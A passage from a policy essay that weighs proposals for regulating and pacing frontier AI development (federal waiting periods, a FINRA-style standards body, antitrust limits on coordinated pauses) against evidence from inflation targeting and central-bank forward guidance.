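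A waiting period would also reduce the payoff for racing alone, because a company that automated AI research first could not build an enormous lead so quickly. In the game, it might lower that payoff from 5 towards 3, where mutual restraint becomes stable. The number of days is also as easy to remember as an inflation target. But it is hard to decide which models have "significantly greater capabilities" and so must wait. A developer could avoid the rule by increasing capabilities in many small steps, unless the regulator adds them together.

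Amodei does not want the federal law to replace stricter state laws or lawsuits over harm. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but thinks Anthropic's idea of good practice is still far from adequate.

### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had proposed a different kind of authority in July. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American brokerage firms fund and that supervises them under government oversight. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts this with Amodei's preference for a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block models from the agency's first day.

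In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that the new body choose benchmarks and update them regularly. A model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". Its developer would at first submit it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*.

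A single body with its own benchmarks would solve the problem of companies' mismatched thresholds. Fortune (2026) also judged the plan politically astute, because President Trump's administration had repeatedly rejected a licensing system but might accept something that began as self-regulation. Within days the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body in September.

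If passing the tests becomes compulsory once they work well, a company that dislikes binding rules has a reason to cooperate during the voluntary stage just enough to look responsible, but not enough to show that the tests work. A fixed date for making the tests compulsory would remove that incentive, though legislators could still postpone the date.

Experts at the Council on Foreign Relations also see a problem with companies paying for their own assessment, as bond issuers paid the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. They recommend that no AI company's money should influence the definition of "safe", and that industry should pay only for shared testing tools. They also stress that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, so even an honest and independent body might set the wrong threshold.

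### Who would control the authority

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers and was his AI czar until March 2026, rejects most of this. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his reply to the two companies that they are the frontier and can slow down whenever they like. He said they should not ask for an approval system or a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He thinks they are already disciplined by market pressure and product liability, the duty to pay for harm a product causes. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

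Sacks suspects regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the body that is supposed to regulate it. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column by Erick Erickson that he says Anthropic's Claude mostly wrote, supports him by citing the Civil Aeronautics Board, an American regulator that never approved a new major airline in 40 years. The column argues that audits would protect large AI companies in the same way. A $20 million audit would take 0.1 percent of annual revenue from a company that earns $20 billion, but 40 percent from one that earns $50 million.

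Existing laws partly address the concern about small companies, since SB 53 imposes its main duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Regulatory capture remains a serious danger for a pacing rule, because the rule could protect whichever company is ahead when it takes effect. A rule that limits everyone's rate of progress equally would preserve the leader's advantage by law, while one that limits only models beyond the current frontier would let competitors catch up. Amodei's principles don't specify which type of limit to use, and his company would benefit from the first.

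Liability alone is a poor substitute for an outside authority when the risk is a rare catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $5 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $5 billion. Liability works better for ordinary harms that a company can afford to pay for. Europe is strengthening liability for such harms with rules that treat software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026.

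Sacks's other suggestion, that the companies simply slow down, assumes that they are in something like an assurance game and can trust one another.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, a critic of technology companies' manifestos, criticizes Amodei's proposals from the opposite direction. He believes Amodei is sincere but thinks the proposals would all benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic would revise them if they got in its way. Karpf objects to letting an industry design its own rules. He points out that supervisors can work inside banks only because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Without that force, he expects oversight closer to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

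Karpf was responding to Amodei's first essay on pacing, from September, which relied more on companies' own action. The November principles meet part of his objection by giving government the power to block models, but they don't resolve his question of who should write the rules, since the head of a leading AI company still wrote the first draft. This matters to rivals as much as to the public. A developer that believes its strongest competitor designed the threshold will think that competitor is using the regulator against it, and will look for ways to evade the regulator.

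### The fear of losing ground to China

An American law cannot bind Chinese developers, so opponents fear that it would slow only American ones. Amodei shares some of this concern. He thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that a complete stop to AI development is infeasible and undesirable.

As a rough calculation, suppose American developers are six months ahead and a law cuts their speed by half. If Chinese developers continue at full speed, the gap closes by half a month every month and is gone after a year. If restrictions on chips cut Chinese developers' speed by a quarter, the lead lasts two years. Amodei relies on slowing Chinese developers in this way. He would combine domestic regulation with export controls, limits on Chinese access to foreign data centres, better protection of model weights, and action against distillation, the practice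 of training a model on a stronger model's answers.

Distillation also strengthens the case for a slowdown, because if Chinese developers advance partly by copying American models, they will slow down somewhat when American developers do. But setting a safe length for the delay requires estimating how fast developers in both countries are advancing, and a government that sees its lead shrinking will be tempted to lift the limit. American developers who expect that will prepare to race again. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has instead called for a US-led international forum, which would reach further than a national law if China agreed to join.

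### What competition law allows

Developers who don't want to wait for legislators could agree among themselves to stop at a threshold. Alaga and Schuett warned that such a deal might break antitrust law, and a lawsuit was filed on those grounds in September 2026.

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as deals to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without weighing their benefits. They judge most others case by case. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines which kinds of cooperation between AI developers might raise antitrust problems. The table arranges the main kinds by how directly they limit competition.

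| Agreement between developers | Why it might be illegal | Legal danger |
|---|---|---|
| Share reports of safety incidents or methods of testing | Rivals might learn each other's product plans | Lower |
| Adopt common technical standards | The standard might shut out smaller competitors | Lower to moderate |
| Pause when a model crosses a shared threshold | The companies limit what they produce | High |
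| Divide research fields or customers | The companies stop competing in parts of the market | High |

The agreement that would do most for mutual restraint is therefore among the riskiest legally, and good intentions may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

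The September suit covers paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that the four companies illegally agreed to slow down when their leaders responded favourably, on the same day, to Amodei's first essay on pacing. The users say that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. They accept that each company may slow down by itself and object only to "collective restraint", according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). It is difficult for the plaintiffs to show that public replies to an essay amount to an agreement, because similar behaviour alone does not prove a conspiracy.

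The safest course is therefore for each company to make its own commitment, as Alaga and Schuett suggested. Promises that depend on rivals' conduct are riskier. In 1992 the US Justice Department sued several large airlines for using a shared fare database to signal planned price changes to one another, then withdrawing or altering those changes depending on how rivals responded. A company that publicly says "we will hold if you hold" is sending rivals a similar signal about safety, though a court might well view its purpose more favorably.

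Government clearance could take several forms. Felstead considers both official guidance and new legislation, and Amodei asked in September for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Guidance or a promise from the Justice Department not to prosecute would reassure some companies, but private plaintiffs could still sue for three times their losses. Only Congress can fully remove that threat, and it has already limited private claims to actual losses for research ventures that register with the government. A waiver for conversations would also leave open whether the companies could act together on what they discussed.

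A law requiring every developer to wait at the same threshold would avoid most of this, because the companies would be obeying the government without needing an agreement. Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, have promised to make AI legislation a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

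## Does announcing a number anchor expectations? Evidence from inflation targets

Supporters and sceptics of safety thresholds disagree first about whether an announcement can change expectations by itself. New Zealand adopted the first inflation target in 1989, so there are more than three decades of evidence on this question.

### Bond markets in Britain, Sweden and the United States

The best evidence that targets work comes from Gürkaynak, Levin and Swanson's *Does Inflation Targeting Anchor Long-Run Inflation Expectations?* (2010). They compared interest rates on ordinary government bonds with those on inflation-indexed bonds, whose payments rise with prices. The gap between the two rates shows the compensation investors want for expected inflation and for the risk that inflation will be higher than expected. Using bonds of different lengths, they calculated this compensation for the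 single year between nine and ten years ahead. In standard economic models, the effects of today's shocks have faded by then, so news about this month's prices should hardly move the measure if expectations are anchored.

They isolated the news in each statistical release by subtracting what professional forecasters had predicted a few days earlier, then checked how far the bond measure moved on the day of the release. The table shows its response to a typical surprise (one standard deviation) in core consumer prices, in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

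| Country and period | Inflation target? | Days with news | Response to unexpectedly high prices | Did news as a whole move the measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998–2005 | No | 787 | +1.5 | Yes |
| Britain, 1993–April 1997 | Yes, but the government set interest rates | 237 | +2.6 | Yes |
| Britain, July 1998–2005 | Yes, with an independent central bank | 480 | −0.8 | Not clearly |
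| Sweden, 1996–2005 | Yes | 514 | −0.3 | No |

Britain is the most informative case because it had a target in both periods. In September 1992 it left the European system of linked exchange rates, and the bond measure jumped by about 2.5 percentage points in a week. The government announced a 2.5 percent inflation target the next month, but the measure did not noticeably fall. The chancellor, a politician, still set interest rates. In May 1997 a new chancellor, Gordon Brown, unexpectedly gave that power to the Bank of England. The measure fell by 0.75 points that day, and from early 1998 to 2005 it stayed between about 2 and 3 percent.

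Investors also responded earlier, when Brown's predecessor, Kenneth Clarke, did something difficult to meet a target they had doubted. In September 1994 he raised interest rates before inflation had picked up, which was unpopular, and long-term interest rates fell.

The American result suggests that announcing a number helps anchor expectations even when a central bank already keeps inflation low. The Federal Reserve had kept inflation low without a target, yet economic news kept changing investors' expectations of inflation a decade ahead. Forecasters also disagreed more in the United States than in Britain. In late 2001, about two thirds of British forecasters expected inflation to be within 0.1 percentage points of the target nine quarters later. Only a third of American forecasters gave the most common forecast of average inflation over ten years, about 2.5 percent, and the other forecasts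 ranged from 1.5 to 3.2 percent.

These differences are modest. News explained 4 percent of the daily changes in the American measure and 3 percent in the British measure after Britain's central bank became independent. The main difference was that unexpectedly high prices raised the long-run measure in the United States but not in Britain. With only three countries, it is also hard to separate the effect of a target from the effects of the countries' other differences.

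### Countries that did without a target

Ball and Sheridan (2004), in *Does Inflation Targeting Matter?*, compared seven rich countries that adopted inflation targets in the 1990s with thirteen that did not. Average inflation in the countries with targets fell from 5.8 percent in the years after 1985 to 1.9 percent under targeting. Average inflation in the other countries fell from 3.7 percent to about the same level, a drop about 2.2 points smaller.

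They also started with higher inflation. Ball and Sheridan attribute most of the difference to regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. They give the example of a baseball player who starts sleeping next to his bat after a terrible season. He will probably hit better the next year, but he would have improved without the bat in his bed.

Adjusting for each country's initial inflation rate shrank the apparent benefit of a target from 2.2 percentage points to 0.55, which could easily be due to chance. The adjusted equation implies that a country starting at 5.8 percent would have reached about 2.4 percent without a target. The countries with targets reached 1.9 percent, so most of their fall in inflation would probably have happened anyway.

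Ball and Sheridan also found no benefit for long-term interest rates, which should fall if people expect less inflation. Their most direct test of anchoring gave a less clear result. Before targeting, an extra percentage point of past inflation raised official forecasts of next year's inflation by 0.71 points in both groups of countries. Afterwards, it raised them by 0.43 points in countries with targets and 0.66 points in the others. Targets may have improved anchoring, but there were too few countries and years to rule out chance.

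Critics think this method would miss a real effect. In a comment on the paper, Mark Gertler objected that many countries without formal targets followed very similar policies in practice. He also pointed out that high inflation may have led countries to adopt targets, which then helped bring it down. Controlling for initial inflation could hide the targets' contribution. Geraats, an economist at Cambridge, used simulations to show that such tests can fail to detect a target that works well.

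Bhalla and Loungani (2023) later compared each country that adopted a target with a weighted blend of similar countries and found significant reductions in inflation in about a third of cases. *An assessment of the performance of inflation targeting* likewise concludes that the credit given to targets "has run ahead of the evidence".

The bond study and the country comparison can be reconciled. A central bank can bring inflation down by raising interest rates, whether or not it has announced a number. A number may then help investors judge where inflation will settle, as long as they trust the bank to act. Similarly, rivals could learn to expect delays from a developer that always delayed dangerous models, even if it published no threshold, but a threshold would help them predict when it would next delay one. The sceptics are right that the announcement does little by itself, as Britain found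 between 1992 and 1997.

### Firms and households that do not know the number

Bond traders have money at stake and follow central banks closely, but most people who set prices and wages pay much less attention. Kumar, Coibion and colleagues (2015), in *Inflation Targeting Does Not Anchor Inflation Expectations*, surveyed managers in New Zealand, where the inflation target was almost 25 years old. They recruited 3,153 firms in the first wave, starting in September 2013, and questioned some of them again over the next two years.

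They tested five signs of anchoring, and the managers' answers failed all of them:

- **Closeness to the target.** In late 2014 inflation was about 1 percent and professional forecasters expected 1.7 percent over the next year. Managers expected 4.7 percent on average.
- **Agreement.** About a fifth of managers expected 2 percent inflation over the next five to ten years, another fifth expected 5 percent, and another fifth expected between 5 and 10 percent.
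- **Confidence.** The typical margin of uncertainty around a manager's own forecast was 2 percentage points.
- **Stability.** Managers often changed their one-year forecasts by 5 points or more between surveys.
- **Independence from short-run news.** Managers who expected one point more inflation over the next year also expected about 0.7 points more over the next five to ten years. With anchored expectations, the figure would have been between 0.1 and 0.2.

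Managers' expectations were poorly anchored because few knew the target, not because they distrusted the central bank. Only 12 percent knew that the target was 2 percent, and about half thought it was 5 percent or more. Of those who knew the right figure, 89 percent expected long-run inflation between 1 and 3 percent. Those who thought the target was 4 percent expected about 4 percent inflation. When the researchers asked 50 managers whether the bank could control inflation over the next five to ten years, 49 said yes.

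*Monetary Policy Communications and Their Effects on Household Inflation Expectations* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber, 2022) reports an experiment on how learning the inflation target affects people's inflation expectations. The experiment surveyed nearly 20,000 people in the United States in 2018. Fewer than one in five knew the Federal Reserve's 2 percent target, and almost 40 percent thought it was 10 percent or more. The researchers randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of eight groups that each received different information, such as the target or the Federal Reserve's full policy statement.

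Reading a simple fact, such as the inflation target, lowered people's inflation forecasts for the next year by 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points compared with the control group. Reading the full statement had about the same effect, while reading a *USA Today* article about the same meeting had only half the effect. To test whether people were just repeating any number they had read, one group read that the U.S. population had grown by 2 percent over three years.

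More than half of the effect had gone after three months, and all of it had gone after six. The experiment is not a strict test of anchoring, because it measured only expectations of inflation over the next year. But it shows that people respond to a target when they hear it, and that one message is not enough to change their expectations for long.

Competing AI developers are more like bond traders than like New Zealand managers. There are few of them, they have specialists who can read a safety framework, and a rival's plans affect their business directly. Kumar and colleagues also found that managers with more competitors made smaller errors about the target. The managers who trusted the central bank but had the wrong number for its target are a more relevant warning for AI. Because companies describe their thresholds differently, a developer could trust a rival's promise and still expect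 it to stop at the wrong point.

### How repeated misses loosen an anchor

People who know an inflation target still have to decide how much a miss should change their expectations. *Anchored Inflation Expectations* (Carvalho, Eusepi and colleagues, 2023) models this decision. In the model, people are unsure where inflation will settle, so they keep a running estimate and correct it when their short-run forecasts turn out wrong. While the errors are small, people treat them as noise and give a bad quarter little weight against a long history. If the errors become large enough, people suspect that the long-run rate has changed and give much more weight to recent figures.

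The central bank can prevent this by keeping the errors small. If it lets them grow, long-run expectations start to follow short-run surprises, and higher expectations can then push up wages and prices, causing further errors. The economists estimated the model using only inflation and short-term forecasts, yet it accurately predicted the long-term expectations reported in surveys, which is good evidence for this account.

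A simplified calculation shows how much the change in weight matters. Suppose inflation has been 2 percent for ten years and then runs at 5 percent for one year. People who weigh all quarters equally raise their long-run estimate to about 2.3 percent. If they instead move their estimate a tenth of the way towards each new quarterly figure, it reaches 3.0 percent. Gati (2021) estimated a typical weight close to a tenth in a related model, in which people gradually become more sensitive as their errors grow. She also found that inflation below the forecast loosened expectations more than inflation the same amount above it.

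A short record weakens an anchor even among people who weigh all past quarters equally. If inflation had been 2 percent for only three years before the bad year, they would raise their estimate to 2.75 percent. The oldest AI safety framework is only about three years old. Developers also face few real tests of a promise to stop, so each test should count for more than a single quarter of inflation data. One broken or withdrawn promise could therefore change rivals' expectations considerably.

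### Argentina raised its target and Turkey kept its own

Argentina's central bank began missing its inflation targets almost as soon as it set them. Inflation was about 40 percent in 2016, when the target was 25 percent, according to a column in the Buenos Aires Times. In 2017 it was 24.8 percent, and the target range was 12 to 17 percent.

On 28 December 2017 Argentina's government raised its inflation targets. *Press Conference* (2017), a notice from the central bank (BCRA), lists the cabinet chief, two ministers and the bank's president, Federico Sturzenegger, at the announcement. The target for 2018 had been 8 to 12 percent, according to Business Recorder's *Argentina eases inflation targets, allowing monetary policy shift* (2017).

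| Year | Earlier target | Target after 28 December 2017 | Actual inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8–12% | 15% | about 48% |
| 2019 | 5% | 10% | about 54% |
| 2020 | 5% | 5% | about 36% |

The change had a reasonable defence. A source told MercoPress (2017) that the old targets "had lost credibility, so they no longer served to anchor expectations". BCRA (2018) later argued that the new path matched the pace at which inflation had been falling in the second half of 2017. Economists already expected 16.6 percent inflation for 2018, according to BloombergQuint's *Argentina Accepts Faster Inflation in Bid to Boost Economy* (2017), so the new target was much closer to their forecasts. One analyst quoted there thought the change was reasonable in theory but warned that the message "could backfire".

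In January 2018 the central bank cut its interest rate twice, by 0.75 points each time. The first cut came on the day members of Congress published an estimate of 3.1 percent inflation for December alone. BBVA Research's *Argentina Economic Outlook* (2018) reported soon afterwards that analysts' median forecast had risen to 19.4 percent and that the peso had lost as much as 10 percent in a month. The forecast was now 4.4 points above the target, compared with 6.6 points above the middle of the old range, but it was 2.8 points higher than before. Analysts had apparently taken the higher target as a sign that the government would accept still more inflation.

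In May 2018 Argentina asked the International Monetary Fund for help. Sturzenegger resigned in June, and later that year the bank abandoned inflation targets altogether. The new targets were only one cause of this crisis. A severe drought, rising American interest rates and a large government deficit also hurt the peso.

Keeping a target unchanged does not necessarily anchor expectations, as Turkey's experience shows. Its central bank has had a 5 percent inflation target since 2012, but inflation was above 5 percent at the end of every year through 2025. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who argued that high interest rates cause inflation, removed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021. The bank then cut its interest rate from 19 to 14 percent in the last four months of 2021, although inflation was rising. By October 2022, inflation had reached about 85 percent. The president's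 views on interest rates would have been a better guide to future inflation than the target.

Britain had better results when it changed its target in December 2003. The government adopted a different price index and set a new target of 2 percent, which Gürkaynak and colleagues note effectively raised the target by slightly less than half a point. The bond measure rose by about 0.4 points and stayed there. Investors adjusted to the new number without becoming less certain about the bank's intentions. Unlike Argentina's central bank, the Bank of England had several years of success behind it and was not excusing a missed target.

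### The surge of 2021 to 2023

Ball and Sheridan warned that the calm 1990s were a weak test, and that targets might still help in a shock as large as those of the 1970s. Such a shock came after the Covid-19 pandemic. American inflation reached 9.1 percent in June 2022, the highest in four decades. That month the median respondent in the University of Michigan's consumer survey expected inflation of 3.1 percent a year over the next five to ten years, only about half a point more than before the pandemic. By Bernanke's test, these expectations were fairly well anchored. The Federal Reserve raised its interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5 percent by mid-2023, and inflation fell to about 3 percent without a recession.

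*Learning and Anchoring*, a recent working paper, attributes this to what people had learned from earlier policy. In its model, people infer the central bank's aims from its behaviour. When a bank has shown that it cares about keeping unemployment steady, short-run expectations become more sensitive to supply shocks, but long-run expectations become more stable. One likely reason is that people who know a bank will tolerate some temporary inflation to protect jobs have less cause to think a surge means it has given up its long-run goal. On this account, much of the anchoring came from the bank's record.

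We can't tell from the surge how much the targets themselves contributed, because there was no longer a large group of rich countries without one to compare against. The Federal Reserve had adopted a 2 percent target in 2012, and by 2021 almost every rich country had a numerical goal for inflation.

The anchor held less well afterwards. In April 2025, as the United States announced large tariffs, the Michigan survey's long-run figure rose to 4.4 percent, higher than at the peak of the surge, although inflation was only a little above 2 percent. Mesquita (2025) offers one explanation in a model where people pay too much attention to prices that change often and visibly, such as those of food and fuel. Shocks to these prices can unsettle long-run beliefs even when other prices are steady. The tariffs were at least as visible as such price changes. AI developers may make a similar mistake if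 a rival's product launch affects their expectations more than its less visible work on safeguards.

### Four conditions for an AI threshold

The evidence supports four conditions under which an announced number can anchor expectations.

| Condition | AI developer | AI regulator |
|---|---|---|
| A record of delivery | Short and mixed | Barely begun |
| An effective instrument | Yes for its own models, no for the industry | Yes within its territory, if it can block a model |
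| An attentive audience | Yes | Yes |
| No relaxation under pressure | Not for promises to stop | Doubtful |

AI thresholds have a clear advantage over inflation targets because their audience, rival developers, pays close attention. But attentive rivals also notice when a promise is weakened. British investors adjusted to a change of less than half a point in the inflation target, and Anthropic's rivals almost certainly noticed when it removed its general promise to pause.

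A developer can keep a promise about its own conduct by withholding its model, but it has no way to limit the danger from the whole industry. A regulator with the power to block models is more like a central bank, although its power ends at the border. Under SB 53, California can't block a model just because its developer set the threshold too high.

Building a record takes time. The Bank of England's independence changed expectations within a day, but nobody could call them firmly anchored until inflation had stayed low for several years. Anthropic's record on its biological-weapons filters should help rivals believe its promises about safeguards, but it is weaker evidence that the company would stop if a model crossed a threshold. The European Commission's enforcement powers are only a few months old, so developers have little experience to help them predict how it would treat a valuable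 model that did so.

The last condition still allows some revisions. Britain's change in 2003 suggests that an announcer can safely change its number while it is meeting the old one and has a technical reason. A developer could correct a badly written threshold while its models are still far below it. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when it was already struggling to rule out that its models had reached one research threshold, which is closer to Argentina's position in December 2017. New York dropped its planned ban on unreasonably dangerous models, which gives developers reason to doubt that a legal threshold would survive pressure either.

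## Does a promise survive the crossing of its threshold? Evidence from forward guidance

Anthropic's promise to pause concerned one future moment, which makes it more like forward guidance than an inflation target. Between 2011 and 2021, the central banks of the United States, Britain and Australia each told the public how long they expected to leave interest rates unchanged, specifying an unemployment rate or a year. All three later replaced or abandoned their guidance, but only the Australian bank did so after markets had stopped believing it.

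### Forecasts and commitments

In August 2011 the Federal Reserve announced that it expected to keep its interest rate exceptionally low until at least mid-2013. The following January it changed the date to late 2014. In *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012) pointed out that such a date can mean two things. It can be a forecast that the economy will be weak and that the Fed will respond in its usual way, which they called Delphic guidance, after the Greek oracle. Or it can be a promise to keep rates low even if the economy recovers sooner, which they called Odyssean guidance, after Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast.

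Both kinds of guidance lead to the same interest rates as long as the forecast is right. If the economy recovers early, a central bank that made a forecast will raise rates, but one that promised to keep them low will not.

A central bank's promise of low rates encourages people to borrow and spend, but people who mistake it for a forecast may conclude that the bank expects bad years ahead and do the opposite. In the Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013), the bank's rate-setters worried that people might interpret an announcement of low rates this way and cut their spending.

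If the Fed signals higher future rates purely because it has become stricter, forecasters should expect more unemployment and less inflation. Campbell and colleagues found that between 1994 and 2007, American forecasters instead expected less unemployment and more inflation after signals of higher rates, apparently because they concluded that the Fed knew something good about the economy. In *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis*, Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2016) later traced these responses almost entirely to Delphic guidance, which reveals the Fed's view of the economy rather than committing it to a policy.

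### What a promise should do in theory, and what economists measure

Economists became interested in Odyssean guidance because a central bank whose interest rate is near zero can hardly cut it further, but can still influence what people expect of later rates. Eggertsson and Woodford (2003), in *The Zero Bound on Interest Rates and Optimal Monetary Policy*, showed that buying bonds achieves nothing in their model if people expect the bank to consider only current and future conditions once the crisis is over. A credible promise to make up later for the cuts it could not make removes most of the damage.

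In standard models, such promises have extremely large effects. In the simplest version, suppose a central bank announces a one-percentage-point cut that will last for one quarter, five years from now, and leaves inflation-adjusted interest rates unchanged until then. Spending rises at once by as much as it would after an immediate cut, and it stays higher for all five years. Inflation today depends on spending in all those quarters, so it rises about 20 times as much as it would after the immediate cut.

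*The Forward Guidance Puzzle* (Del Negro, Giannoni and Patterson, 2023) compared standard models' predictions with surveys of professional forecasters. Guidance that interest rates would stay low raised expected output and inflation, but by 28 and 8 times less, respectively, than the models imply. The paper suggests explaining the gap with a model in which new people continually replace existing ones, so distant events matter less to those alive today. Doubts about whether the central bank would keep its promise could also reduce the effect. Both explanations are plausible for AI companies, which change their leaders and plans quickly and have good reason to doubt one another.

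### Britain's 7 percent

On 7 August 2013 the Bank of England (2013) announced that it did not intend to raise its interest rate from 0.5 percent at least until unemployment had fallen to 7 percent. Three "knockouts" would cancel this guidance:

- The bank thought it more likely than not that inflation would be 2.5 percent or higher in 18 to 24 months.
- The public's medium-term inflation expectations were no longer well anchored.
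- The bank's financial stability committee judged that low rates had become a serious threat that regulators could not contain.

The bank wanted to know how much slack the economy had, meaning workers and equipment that firms could use without pushing up inflation. Nobody can measure slack directly, so the bank chose unemployment as a proxy because the figure is well known, fairly steady and rarely revised by much.

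Unemployment was then 7.8 percent, and reaching the threshold would take about 750,000 more jobs, according to City A.M.'s *Bank of England rates unlikely to increase until second half of 2016*. How long that would take depended on productivity. About 30 million people in Britain had jobs, so employment had to grow by 2.5 percent. If output grows by 2.5 percent a year and output per worker grows by 1.5 percent, employers need about 1 percent more workers each year, and unemployment reaches the threshold in two and a half years. If productivity doesn't grow, employers need 2.5 percent more workers each year, and unemployment reaches the threshold in one year.

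Productivity barely grew. In the six months after the announcement, almost half a million more people found work, and unemployment fell below 7 percent in February 2014, as the Bank of England (2014) reported that May. Mark Carney, the bank's governor, had argued that the threshold was robust to uncertainty about productivity, because if productivity recovered and unemployment fell slowly, rates would stay low for longer. But when unemployment fell quickly, the bank did not want to raise rates either. Its *Inflation Report February 2014* estimated that slack still amounted to 1 to 1.5 percent of national output, so unemployment, the proxy for slack, had reached its threshold before the slack was used up.

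The bank therefore issued new guidance with no unemployment threshold. It said that it saw room to use up more slack before raising rates, that increases would be gradual, and that rates would probably settle well below their old average of 5 percent.

Specialists understood the guidance fairly well. In a Reuters poll in late January 2014, economists had brought forward their expected date for 7 percent unemployment by about 18 months, but their expected date for the first rate increase by only six months. If they had expected the Bank of England to raise rates as soon as unemployment reached 7 percent, both dates should have moved by about the same amount. Short-term interest rates rose after the new guidance, according to the Bank's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee Meeting* (2014).

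The wider public knew much less about the guidance. Surveys commissioned by the bank found that at least three quarters of companies could pick it from a list of options, but only about a fifth of households could. Among households, 23 percent said the guidance made them expect low rates for longer, while 13 percent said it made them expect an earlier increase.

The Bank of England kept its promise not to raise rates before unemployment reached 7 percent. This took little resolve, because inflation had already fallen to the bank's 2 percent target. In June 2014, after Governor Mark Carney hinted that rates might rise sooner than markets expected, the member of parliament Pat McFadden still compared the bank to an unreliable boyfriend. The bank did not raise rates until November 2017, more than three and a half years after unemployment reached the threshold.

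### The Federal Reserve's 6.5 percent

The Fed adopted an unemployment threshold in December 2012, eight months before Britain did. The Federal Reserve (2012) replaced the most recent date in its rate guidance, mid-2015, with economic conditions. It expected to keep its rate between zero and 0.25 percent at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5 percent, it projected inflation of no more than 2.5 percent one to two years ahead, and longer-term inflation expectations remained well anchored.

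Bernanke preferred such conditions to a date because markets could work out the timing themselves. If the economy weakened, investors would expect low rates for longer, and long-term rates would fall without a new announcement. Treasury & Risk (2012) reported that he called this an "automatic stabilizer".

Many newspaper readers got a simpler message from the headline *Fed ties rates to joblessness; 6.5% is target* (Appelbaum, 2012), which presented the threshold as a goal. Bernanke kept correcting this impression, saying in March 2013 that the conditions were "thresholds, not triggers" (*Transcript of Chairman Bernanke's Press Conference*). Traders seem to have understood him. *The Effects of Policy Guidance on Perceptions of the Fed's Reaction Function* (Femia, Friedman and Sack, 2013) found that market participants came to expect the Fed to wait for lower unemployment than they had previously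 thought.

The Fed's projections did not show unemployment reaching the 6.5 percent threshold until 2015, according to MReport. Unemployment again fell faster than projected. In December 2013 Bernanke said that rates would probably stay near zero "well past the time" unemployment fell below 6.5 percent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Bernanke’s Press Conference* (2013). By February 2014 unemployment was 6.7 percent. In March the Fed dropped the threshold and said that it would consider a wide range of information instead.

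When the Fed replaced its unemployment threshold with vaguer guidance, investors looked for another number. Janet Yellen, the new chair, told reporters that day that the first rate increase might come about six months after the Fed stopped buying bonds, and short-term bond yields jumped. The Fed stopped buying in October 2014 but didn't raise rates until December 2015, when unemployment was about 5 percent. Vague guidance can thus make a passing remark more influential than the speaker intended.

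### Thresholds and triggers

Bernanke distinguished a threshold, which permits action, from a trigger, which requires it. Once unemployment reached 6.5 percent, the Fed could raise rates, but it had not said it would. The idea was originally closer to a trigger. Campbell and colleagues describe Evans's proposal that the Fed pledge to begin raising rates if unemployment fell below 7 percent or expected inflation rose above 3 percent.

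The difference matters even more for AI developers, because their promises cover the opposite side of the line.

| Type of announcement | Before the line | After the line |
|---|---|---|
| Central bank's threshold | The bank keeps rates low | The bank decides afresh |
| Central bank's trigger | The bank keeps rates low | The bank must raise rates |
| Developer's point of review | The developer carries on | The developer decides afresh |
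| Developer's if-then commitment | The developer carries on | The developer must add safeguards, delay or stop |

A central bank's threshold restricts the bank only until the economy reaches it. Because an AI developer is unrestricted until its model reaches a capability threshold, a threshold that merely permits action at that point never restricts the developer. If rivals are to learn anything from what AI companies call a capability threshold, it has to be a trigger in Bernanke's sense, meaning that reaching it requires action.

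The British and American cases are therefore weaker evidence about AI than they appear. Neither bank had promised to do anything difficult once its threshold was reached, and because inflation was low, neither had much reason to break its promise before then. The Australian bank's promise, however, later became painful to keep.

### Australia and the year 2024

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the Reserve Bank of Australia cut its interest rate to 0.25 percent and gave forward guidance about when the rate might rise. It also set a target for the yield on three-year government bonds, which affects what Australians pay on fixed-rate mortgages. If the yield rose clearly above the target, the bank could buy bonds to push it down. The yield fell by 0.24 percentage points on the day of the announcement.

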